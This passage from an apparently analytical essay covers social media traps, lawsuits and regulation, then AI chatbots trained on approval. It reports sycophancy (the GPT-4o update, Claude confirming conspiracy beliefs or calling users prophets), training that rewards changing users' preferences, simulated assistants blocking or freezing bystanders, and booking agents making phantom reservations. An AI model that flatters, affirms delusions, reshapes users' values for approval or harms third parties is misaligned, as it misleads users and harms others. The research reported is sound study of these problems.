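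### Reasons for doubt

Social media also gives people much that they value. Allcott and colleagues cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users, beyond what they pay for it. Even the low figure is more than twice the $20 billion the researchers attribute to self-control problems. Bursztyn and colleagues would reply that such estimates measure what people would lose if they left while everyone else stayed. But a platform also helps isolated people find others like them, and some of those people would be much worse off if it closed.

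Fifty-four per cent of Instagram users and 40 per cent of TikTok users would not pay anything to have the whole campus leave the platform. In the example with the 100 students, closing the app would help 80 and make the other 20 worse off, though they had done nothing wrong by enjoying it.

The size of the trap is also uncertain. Sixty per cent of TikTok users would pay for everyone to take a four-week break, but only 33 per cent said they would prefer a world without TikTok. For Instagram, 46 per cent would pay for the break and 57 per cent said they would prefer a world without the app. A shared break is different from abolishing an app, but the measured size of the trap clearly depends on which one users are asked about.

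The students who answered may have been unusual as well. Only about half of those who began the surveys agreed to take part in a deactivation study, and women were over-represented. The campus-wide deactivation was also uncertain, because the researchers promised to carry it out only if they could recruit two-thirds of a university's students. Participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of that at about 45 per cent. Students who thought it more likely were keener for everyone to leave, which suggests that doubts about whether it would happen did not inflate the result. Older adults may care less about missing out and might well answer differently.

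Researchers on both teams have competing interests. Some of Bursztyn's team founded Nomo, a company that encourages groups to take time off social media together. Gentzkow has consulted on litigation for clients including Facebook.

Researchers also disagree about whether "addiction" is the right word. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual includes gambling disorder but not social media addiction. Surveys that borrow questions from addiction research can make ordinary behaviour look like an illness. In Allcott and colleagues' sample, 84 per cent of people often or always had at least one sign of moderate addiction, but one of those signs was checking their phone as soon as they woke up.

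Allcott and colleagues suggest that it is more useful to ask whether users would keep a particular feature if they could decide in advance. A better film library and autoplay may each add an hour to the time someone spends watching in an evening. If she would choose the library again the next morning but would switch autoplay off, only autoplay is exploiting a lack of self-control. The same question applies to chatbots that people come to depend on. Companies constantly test which features hold users' attention, but an increase in use doesn't show whether users would choose the feature in advance.

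### K.G.M. v. Meta

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury decided the first American case about social media addiction to reach trial. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., said that YouTube and Instagram had hooked her as a child and damaged her mental health. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial.

The jury found that Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, had been negligent in designing their platforms and failed to warn users of the dangers (Novak Jones, *Meta asks California judge to throw out landmark social media addiction verdict*, 2026). It awarded the plaintiff $3 million in compensation, 70 per cent from Meta and 30 per cent from YouTube, and found that both had acted with malice (KFI AM 640, *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether Liability Case*, 2026). It then added $3 million in punitive damages. In California law, malice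 can mean a conscious disregard for other people's safety, so the finding doesn't imply that either company wanted to hurt her.

The verdict concerned one woman, and other juries are free to disagree. The jury did not decide that social media is addictive in a medical sense or that it harms most of its users. By June, more than 3,300 similar cases were pending in California's state courts and another 2,400 in federal court, according to Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case*.

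Both companies asked the judge, Carolyn Kuhl, to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and she refused on 9 June. They had relied on Section 230, a federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Kuhl answered that the case concerned the companies' own design choices and that she had repeatedly told the jury to ignore content (CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case*). She also rejected a free speech defence. Meta appealed in July (ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and so did YouTube.

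Holding a company liable for its design fits Mill's principles better than restricting its users would. K.G.M. was a child when she started using social media, and Mill excluded children from his argument for liberty. The company also pays the damages, while other users remain free to scroll. Courts have been less receptive to claims from third parties. In November, a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts over children's mental health, as Curley reports in *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* (2026).

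Meta also settled a much larger case on 26 August, in an agreement with state attorneys general worth up to $17.1 billion to the states. IBTimes UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law* lists the main changes to Facebook and Instagram, which include a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 and restrictions at night. Part of the settlement depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar measures and making matching payments. Meta urged them to join, but neither did. A company that restricts teenagers by itself may only send them to its rivals, so the companies may be in a collective trap of their own, although Meta also has an obvious interest in its competitors paying.

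### Design rules and age limits

European regulators have concentrated on design. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create for users. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken this law. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains the Commission's concern that an endless supply of new videos could put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false". It could face a fine of up to 6 per cent of its parent company's worldwide turnover.

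The Commission reached a similar preliminary conclusion about Facebook and Instagram in July. In November it added that TikTok's "For You" feed can lead people who watch videos about depression or body image to more and more such videos, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. These findings are the regulators' preliminary view, and the companies can respond before the Commission makes a final decision on whether they broke the law.

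Rules against autoplay and endless scrolling target self-control problems. They would do less about product market traps, because a student who has to press a button for the next video still misses out if she leaves. Bursztyn and colleagues would rather regulators examine features that punish people for staying away, or notifications that play on the fear of missing something. They also consider a tax on use, but warn that it would hurt people who enjoy the platforms and that they can't tell from their student sample how high it should be.

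From 1 January 2027, a new California law will forbid platforms from giving users under 16 autoplay or feeds based on information about them, though these users may keep their accounts. Google, Meta and TikTok sued in November to block the law, arguing that it violates freedom of speech and overrides parents' choices.

Australia went further in December 2025, when it began requiring the major platforms to keep children under 16 from having accounts, with fines for the companies but none for children or parents. In September 2026, the European Commission said it was working on a proposal for a social media ban, according to Eunews (2026).

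In theory, an age limit works better against a trap than against a lack of self-control, because it removes a child's friends from the app along with the child. But that depends on how many of them actually leave. In the example of the 100 students, if a ban removed 80 of them from the app, the second group would still have a reason to sneak back, and the others would then follow one group at a time. An age limit also takes the choice away from children who were using the apps well. Allcott and colleagues think it is unclear whether no use is better for young people than unregulated use. Neither their experiment nor Bursztyn's included anyone under 18.

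Australia's online safety regulator reported in its first figures that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-January 2026. The companies could therefore identify many young users once they had to. But a child may have several accounts, open a new one with a false age or borrow a parent's, and the count doesn't measure whether children are happier.

Better evidence exists on school phone restrictions, which at least 37 American states had introduced by May 2026. A school ban applies to the whole class, so no pupil is the only one missing out during the day. David Figlio and Umut Özek (2025) studied a large school district in Florida after the state introduced restrictions in 2023. Suspensions rose in the first year, especially among Black students, and then began to fall. In the second year, test scores improved slightly and unexcused absences fell, which may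 explain much of the improvement. These students could still use their phones in the evening, so the results are only weak evidence about what a full age limit would do.

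## Since 2023: AI systems that please their users

Users of chatbots such as ChatGPT, which came into wide use in 2023, say what they want in words and can mark each answer good or bad, whereas a social media company has to infer what people want from what they click on and how long they stay. A chatbot also serves one person at a time, and few people use one only because their friends do. But people sometimes approve of answers that harm them, and training can make a chatbot give such answers almost all the time, even if users prefer them only slightly. This counts against the best-judge argument, which implies that a system trained to earn its user's approval should be safe for that user.

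### Training on approval

A chatbot begins as a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it to give answers that people like. Sharma, McCain and colleagues explain in *Who's in Charge?* (2026) that developers commonly collect people's judgements of answers and train a second program, called a preference model, to predict them. The preference model then scores the chatbot's new answers, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score is a proxy for people's approval, which is a proxy for their benefit.

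In the usual formula, the odds that people prefer one answer to another are *e*ᵃ⁻ᵇ to 1, where *a* and *b* are the answers' scores and *e* is about 2.718. Suppose a woman asks whether to leave her job and open a café. One answer praises her courage, and the other warns that the rent would be more than the café is likely to earn. If 60 out of 100 raters prefer the praise, the odds are 3 to 2, so the praise scores about 0.4 higher.

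Training that only maximised the score would produce a chatbot that praised her every time. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the original model. If the original model gave both answers equally often, the odds that the trained chatbot praises her are 3/2 raised to a power that grows as the penalty weakens. At a power of ten, it praises her 98 per cent of the time, so hardly any user would get the warning that 40 in 100 raters wanted.

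The raters also judged the answer before anyone had signed a lease. The woman may give the praise a thumbs-up today and discover the problem with the rent a year later, when nobody is asking for her rating. People can be poor judges of advice even at the time. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) describes a novice with a mistaken theory about a technical problem. A chatbot designed to flatter less corrected the mistake, but the novice ignored the correction and later rated that chatbot unreliable because it had disagreed.

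Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery "sycophancy." Developers have ways to reduce it, such as training on examples that follow written principles, but Sharma and colleagues say human feedback still plays a central part.

### What the objective leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021, first presented in 2020), the computer scientists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out when it becomes harmful to optimise an objective that omits some of what people value. In their model, a person wants more of several features of the world, but resources are limited. A machine receives an objective that counts only some of those features and keeps optimising it for as long as it can.

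Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of these four quantities, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only the first two in the objective because the other two are harder to measure. Suppose the first two start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, and none can fall below zero.

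| Each counted feature | Each omitted feature | Objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the machine does what its designers hoped, but by the last row it destroys all remaining variety and well-being to gain 0.14 on its objective.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under two conditions, the true value eventually falls below any given level, whichever features the objective omits. The first condition is, roughly, that changing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or bad. This holds, for example, if extra amounts of each feature are worth less and less relative to the resources they use. The second is that an omitted feature can fall low enough to do serious damage. In the table, nothing falls below zero, which limits the loss.

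The theorem concerns a machine that never stops optimising, so it doesn't show that a little training on approval does harm. In the table, the best place to stop is the second row. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe remedies. A machine that left the omitted features alone would be safe, but someone would have to identify those features. Alternatively, the person could keep revising the objective to cover what they currently care about most, though a flattered user may see no need to. Revising the objective works if the machine wastes nothing, changes the world no faster than the person can respond, and doesn't hinder the revisions.

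### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's instructions on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

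OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked good on its own, together weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy. Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but it scored well on standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users over the testers and later called this the wrong decision.

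OpenAI already had a rule against such behaviour. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, has an entire section on avoiding sycophancy. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block a release over a model's behaviour even when users' ratings are good.

The quick reversal partly supports the exit argument, since users noticed the problem and complained within days. But this flattery was crude enough for people to share examples as jokes, and a subtler version might have lasted. The episode also counts against the diversity argument. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. They had many different goals, but in two days one company could change how ChatGPT advised all of them.

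### Flattery and judgement

GPT-4o was an extreme case of a common tendency. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted against the poster every time, but the models took the poster's side in 51 per cent of cases. The Decoder describes one case in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The top human reply explained that visitors were meant to take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

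To see whether this affects people, Cheng and colleagues (2025 preprint) had 800 Americans discuss a real conflict in their lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a less sycophantic one. After eight rounds of conversation, those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of being in the right, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were keener to use it again.

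The experiment measured what people said they would do after one conversation, and a forum vote can be wrong. The experiment also compared two chatbots, so it can't show how people would have judged themselves without either. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), which includes a control group, conversations with an ordinary chatbot moderated people's existing leanings, while conversations with a more sycophantic one left them roughly where they were. This suggests that part of the harm is the loss of that moderating effect.

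People can recognise sycophancy when someone asks them to look for it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), users rated highly sycophantic chatbots as far more sycophantic than others. But the novices in *Invisible Saboteurs*, who weren't asked to look for sycophancy, judged the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable. People also reject some advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice from an AI system that justified it badly. Flattery may still persuade them because people rarely ask for reasons to believe that they were right.

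### Companionship, liking and wanting

People also use chatbots for company. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of about 2,000 British adults. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4 per cent did so daily. Most of them used general assistants such as ChatGPT, which weren't designed as companions.

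Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could have caused both changes.

Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than others who had started out similar. This finding is the most likely to mislead, because participants chose how long to chat, and a lonely month might have led someone to talk to ChatGPT more. The researchers did randomly assign people to type or to use one of two voices. At average levels of use, people who heard a warm, expressive voice were less dependent than those who typed, so making a chatbot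 sound more human doesn't always make people more attached to it. That advantage faded with longer use. Four of the 11 researchers worked at OpenAI.

Kirk and colleagues randomly varied how much a chatbot acted as if it wanted a relationship with the user. They adjusted the model's internal workings to change how much it talked about its supposed feelings and experiences and how much interest it showed in the user. Each of 2,028 people talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

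At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But users of the warmer versions felt about 6 points sadder on average when conversations ended, and their sadness grew over the month even as they felt less understood by the chatbot. Much of the increase came in the last week, when they were about to lose access. People came to want the chatbot more even though they liked it less, a pattern Robinson and Berridge describe in some addicts, though the effect here was far milder. After four weeks, Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to participants' mental and social health.

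The result matters for training because raters usually judge a first impression. A developer who relied on the first conversation would overestimate how much people keep enjoying a warm chatbot, and could miss the attachment.

### What happens in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues studied ordinary chatbot use. Two of them worked at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. The team had Claude classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, so that no researcher had to read them. They looked for exchanges that might lead users to form false beliefs, adopt moral judgements that weren't really theirs, or act against their own values.

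Severe risks were rare. The most common, the risk of distorting a user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives and intelligence agencies were conspiring against them. In others, it told users that they were prophets. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software.

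If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, the rate of 0.076 per cent would mean 76,000 severe cases daily. But that rate is uncertain. In a test, over 95 per cent of Claude's classifications were within one severity level of human ratings, so Claude could still have confused neighbouring levels. If it wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, such mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076 per cent. The researchers say they offer a broad picture and not a precise count.

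They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, often because they regretted it. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote for them, then told Claude "it wasn't me". But ratings were above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief.

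This is a serious problem for the exit argument. A man who regrets sending a message Claude wrote can stop asking for them, but one who now believes that his sister is spying on him, and thanks the chatbot for helping him see it, has no reason to leave. His thumbs-up could also help train the next version. Most of the users who had acted on such beliefs still held them when the conversation ended.

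Developers don't have to train on raw ratings, however. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 requests designed to bring out harmful answers, generated 32 answers to each, and chose among them with a preference model trained for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. The harmful kinds of answer, which users appear to prefer, became neither much more nor much less common as a result.

### Preferences that the system changes

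So far the user's values have stayed the same while a chatbot served them badly, but a chatbot might also change those values. Suppose an evening with friends is worth 10 to a man and an evening with a companion chatbot is worth 6. After months of nightly chats, the chatbot is worth 12 to him and his friends only 4. Switching from his friends to the chatbot has improved his evenings from 4 to 12 by his new values, but worsened them from 10 to 6 by his old ones.

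The best-judge argument implies that we should trust the man's judgment, but he has given two answers, and the chatbot helped produce the second. Mill treated a free choice as evidence of what is good for the chooser. That evidence is weaker if the company that profits from a preference also created it. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, because training on user approval reinforces any chatbot behavior that raises approval, including behavior that makes users easier to please.

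Micah Carroll and colleagues analyse the problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They show that training methods which assume fixed preferences can reward a system for influencing people in ways those people may not want. They also compare eight definitions of a well-behaved system that allow for changing preferences, and find that each either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious.

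The man's evenings show why a good definition is hard to find. Judging them by his current values would give the company credit for changing those values, but if we used his original values, we would also have to object when a teacher gives a bored teenager a love of chess. Friends, books and schools all change what people want, often for the better, so a ban on influence would rule out much of what makes advice valuable.

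*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025), by Hannah Rose Kirk and others, argues that developers should study the relationship between user and AI as well as individual answers. They use "socioaffective alignment" to mean fitting AI systems to human goals while accounting for how the system and the user's social and emotional life affect each other. This identifies what to measure, but someone still has to decide which changes count as harm.

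So far the evidence of changed preferences is limited. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial became more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) bases the claim in its title on five studies with 3,075 people, one lasting three weeks. Neither the trial nor these studies show that people's deeper values changed, or that such effects would last for years.

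### Freedom, benefit and reliance

Many people would answer that adults may choose their own companions. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, cited the principle "treat adult users like adults" when he announced plans to allow erotic content for verified adults. Two months earlier, OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Some users said they felt they had lost a friend, and OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days. These users knew what they wanted and why, and some of them may resemble Frankfurt's willing addict more than the unwilling one.

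This is a good reason not to ban companion chatbots, but it doesn't determine how developers should train them. The woman who plans to open a café hasn't asked for flattery, so a chatbot that warns her about the rent doesn't limit her freedom. If she wants encouragement instead, she can ask for it.

Some users also benefit. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who talked to a chatbot every day for a week felt less lonely after each session. On most days they were also less lonely than a control group, though loneliness fell in that group too. Kirk and colleagues found that a month of conversations brought no measurable improvement, but an hour of relief can still be worth having, especially for someone who is housebound and may have no one else to talk to.

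Not all reliance is bad, either. Sharma and colleagues point out that a sailor who uses GPS may forget how to navigate by the stars without losing anything that matters to him. But the young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) described with concern how they lost abilities by overusing chatbots and then lost confidence in themselves.

AI developers try to separate good reliance from bad in their published rules. OpenAI's Model Spec says that the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". Anthropic's constitution for Claude, from January 2026, accepts forms of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, the constitution says Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having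 other sources of support.

But in practice the developer writes the rule for what a person would endorse on reflection, and the chatbot has to infer how it applies to a stranger. Letting others decide this is the danger that Berlin saw in appeals to people's "real" selves, although a chatbot that suggests calling a friend is far less coercive than a government. The developer also has a commercial interest in the answer, because a company that charges a monthly fee loses money if its users decide on reflection to cancel.

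Users could instruct a chatbot in advance to challenge their plans, and to keep doing so when they are upset, much as people set time limits on their apps a day ahead. Developers could also ask users to rate advice a month after receiving it, or after a week without the chatbot. These later ratings would reveal advice that led someone to send a message they regretted, but would be less likely to reveal a false belief that the user still holds.

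Lawmakers have chosen simpler rules. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires companion chatbots to remind users at least every three hours of continuous use that they aren't talking to a human. A California law, in force since January 2026, requires a similar notice when a reasonable person might be misled. It also requires that users known to be under 18 get a reminder every three hours to take a break. Both laws require companies to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts.

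The suicide procedures deal with the most serious cases, but the reminders would do little about sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that an answer came from an AI system and others that it came from a person, and the flattery affected both groups about equally. A three-hour limit would also miss most of the behaviour researchers have studied, since the heaviest user in Fang and colleagues' trial averaged 28 minutes a day.

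## Since 2024: personal AI assistants and everyone else

An AI assistant that can book tables, write job applications and negotiate prices affects people who never talk to it, so it can harm them even when it serves its user perfectly. A chatbot that only flatters its user mostly harms that user. Since 2024, researchers have begun to measure how assistants affect other people, and Meta has promised everyone an assistant of this kind.

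### Superintelligence for everyone

In July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a statement called *Personal Superintelligence*, which promised everyone their own superintelligence, an AI system more capable than any human, to help them reach their goals. He contrasted this with rivals who, he said, wanted to automate all valuable work centrally and leave humanity to live on handouts. His main evidence was that 90 per cent of people farmed to survive two hundred years ago, and that as technology freed them from the fields, they used the time to advance science and health and to enjoy life. He concluded that "people pursuing their individual aspirations is how we have always made progress".

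A longer statement, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), adds an argument about safety. Zuckerberg reasons that people's values conflict, so no single superintelligence could be good to everyone. He would rather many people had assistants that check one another. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, she would win cases she deserved to lose. He expects that if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now, when the side with more money often has the better lawyer.

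Hayek wanted many people to make decisions because no planner could know enough. Zuckerberg adds that many people with equal tools will restrain one another, which is a strong argument against giving the technology only to a few companies or governments. But he mostly compares one owner with equal access for all. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* (2026) points out that he skips the case in between, where everyone has an assistant but some people have much better ones.

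The lawyer example also leaves out court capacity. If suing costs almost nothing, people will probably sue more often. Suppose a court can hear 1,000 cases a year and free lawyers raise the number of new cases from 1,000 to 2,000 a year. The backlog would then grow by 1,000 cases every year, however fair each hearing is.

### What an assistant can take from a bystander

AI researchers use "empowerment" as a technical term for how much a person's actions determine what happens next. They measure it by how much you learn about where someone ends up from knowing what she did. Suppose a woman at a crossroads is equally likely to go in any of four directions, and each leads somewhere different. Knowing her choice identifies one of four places, which is 2 bits of information. If roadworks block two of the roads, so that choosing either leaves her where she is, her empowerment falls to 1.5 bits.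 If someone locks her in her car, all four choices have the same result and her empowerment is zero.

An assistant can try to increase its user's empowerment without knowing what the user wants, so it avoids pursuing a poorly specified objective. This is close to a mathematical version of Zuckerberg's promise. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) examines how this approach affects a bystander, someone who shares the space but whom the assistant isn't trying to help.

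Yang and colleagues add up the bystander's empowerment over a whole episode, once with the trained assistant and once with an assistant that acts at random. If the total is lower with the trained assistant, it has disempowered the bystander. They also prove a theorem about when this happens. Some of the assistant's actions help the user but reduce the bystander's empowerment by at least a certain amount. The bystander loses overall if the trained assistant's extra actions of this kind take away more empowerment than the rest of its behaviour adds. For example, if it takes ten extra actions that each reduce the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.3, and everything else it does adds at most 2, the bystander loses at least 1. The theorem is little more than arithmetic, but it shows that an assistant can harm a bystander without being hostile towards them.

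To see how often this happens, they generated 400 small worlds, each a five-by-five grid with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and bystander walked towards goals that moved once reached. The researchers trained some assistants to increase the user's empowerment and others to work out the user's goal and help with it. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment.

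| What the assistant can do | Increases the user's empowerment | Serves the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one world, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left it there because the user never needed to go that way. The 96 per cent figure comes from assistants that could stop the bystander moving for three turns. Yang and colleagues suspect that a goal-serving assistant treats the bystander's movements as interference, while an empowerment-increasing one already accounts for them. More power therefore didn't always make the assistant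 worse for the bystander, but the choice of objective mattered more as the assistant's power grew. Commercial assistants are closer to the goal-serving kind, since their users tell them what they want.

Yang and colleagues tested the obvious remedy in a further 110 layouts by training the assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This training raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of the 106 layouts where the ordinary assistant had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. It also lowered the user's reward, so a customer would have a reason to buy the ordinary assistant instead.

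These percentages are weak evidence of how often real assistants will harm bystanders. The people were simulated and followed fixed rules, so a blocked bystander never complained or found a way to retaliate. The researchers placed boxes around the user at the start, so helping usually meant moving obstacles in a cramped space. A random assistant is also an odd baseline, especially when it can freeze people, because it sometimes freezes them for no reason, which makes the trained assistant look better.

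Zuckerberg could also object that only the user had an assistant. If the bystander had one too, it might move the boxes back, or the two assistants might keep undoing each other's work. This experiment doesn't show which would happen.

### Better stories that are more alike

An assistant can affect other people without getting in their way, by giving everyone similar ideas. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for young adults. Some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, some for up to five ideas, and the rest had no help. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered AI. Writers who could get up to five ideas scored 8 per cent higher than those without help for novelty and 9 per cent higher for usefulness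 (roughly, how suitable and publishable the story was), and the least creative writers gained the most.

The stories by writers with access to AI were also more similar to one another, by about a tenth of the range of similarity scores among the unaided stories. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer does better with AI but readers get less varied stories.

Someone who reads only one story will probably get a better one if it was written with aid, but a publisher who searches 100 stories for the best might not. Suppose unaided stories have an average quality of 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and aided stories average 5.5 with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 100 unaided stories would typically score about 10, and the best of 100 aided stories about 8. Mill expected society to improve by copying its few most successful experiments, so in his view a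 decline in the best results could outweigh a better average.

Doshi and Hauser didn't find such a loss. The most creative writers did about as well with AI as without it, and similar stories can be equally good. The writers also couldn't discuss their drafts with the AI, which people now do. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* argues that a better division of work between people and AI could preserve variety. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, a review of research on creativity, warns that students and teams who rely on AI for ideas may converge, but finds no single mechanism that explains all the results.

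### Scientists and job applicants

The largest study of this kind is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026). It used a language model to find papers that relied on AI among 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences since 1980. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it led their first project 1.4 years sooner. But the AI papers covered a range of topics 4.6 per cent narrower than other papers, and led to 22 per cent less engagement among the scientists who followed them up. Hao and colleagues think AI draws researchers towards subjects with plenty of data.

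Ambitious scientists at rich universities may be more likely to use AI, which could explain part of its apparent career benefits. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists who had started from similar positions, but those scientists could still have differed in other ways.

The researchers measured the narrowing by comparing batches of AI papers with equal-sized batches of other papers. This does not show that science as a whole covers 4.6 per cent less ground than it would without AI, and AI papers made up only 0.75 per cent of the total. The range of science shrinks only if AI papers replace work on subjects with less data, rather than adding to it. *Does artificial intelligence advance science?* (2026) found that papers using AI combined ideas in more novel ways and had more impact, though the results depended heavily on how researchers used it. The two findings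 could both be true, since each paper can be original while the papers as a group cluster around the same datasets.

Some of the harm may fall on people early in their careers. Hao and colleagues found that teams using AI had two junior scientists on average, compared with nearly three on teams that didn't. Scientists who use AI get promoted sooner, but there may be fewer places for the next group to learn the job.

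Job applications are a clearer example of how a private advantage can disappear once everyone has it. In an experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers on an online labour market, Emma Wiles, Zanele Munyikwa and John Horton (2023) gave a random group software that improved the writing in their CVs, and employers hired people in that group 8 per cent more often. The experiment measured the effect of the software when only some applicants had it.

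In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied what happens when nearly everyone can get help writing cover letters. They used letters from Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. Before language models, employers paid attention to letters tailored to the job, and the applicants who wrote them were more likely to do the work well. Once anyone could produce a tailored letter in seconds, these letters no longer distinguished the better applicants. They estimated that if written applications carried no information, employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often.

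Those figures come from a model of the market. Less able workers gained, but employers got worse matches. No applicant could restore the old signal by writing her own letter, because employers couldn't tell that she had.

### A few models advising everyone

Zuckerberg expects personal assistants to strengthen the protection described in the diversity argument, because each assistant would share its owner's values. He also wants several companies to build models with different values as a further check.

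But people with different goals can get the same advice. Suppose 1,000 people in a city ask their assistants for a quiet beach. Each assistant has a record of its owner's taste in food and music, yet they all recommend the same little-known cove. The cove is then no longer quiet, even though nobody chose badly or imposed anything on anyone else.

Competition between companies may not help much, because their models resemble one another. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues gave open-ended requests to more than 70 language models. When they asked 25 of them for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, most of the answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If each model had chosen independently and at random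 among the three wrong options, their answers would have matched only a third of the time.

A second opinion from another model is therefore less useful than it seems. Two independent advisers who are each wrong 10 per cent of the time are both wrong in one case in 100. If the second is wrong in half the cases where the first is, both are wrong in one case in 20, and they may well agree on the same mistake.

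If people all rely on the same few models to pursue their goals, their mistakes won't be independent, even if they choose those goals themselves. The diversity argument still has some merit, because people can ignore advice, ask for unusual suggestions, or talk to friends who use AI less. Newspapers and school textbooks also gave millions of people the same ideas.

### When every assistant does its job

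In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three rival booking systems have learned to give their users what they want, a guaranteed table, by making phantom reservations. Restaurants respond by overbooking, prices rise with the false demand, and hundreds of people can't get dinner while tables stand empty.

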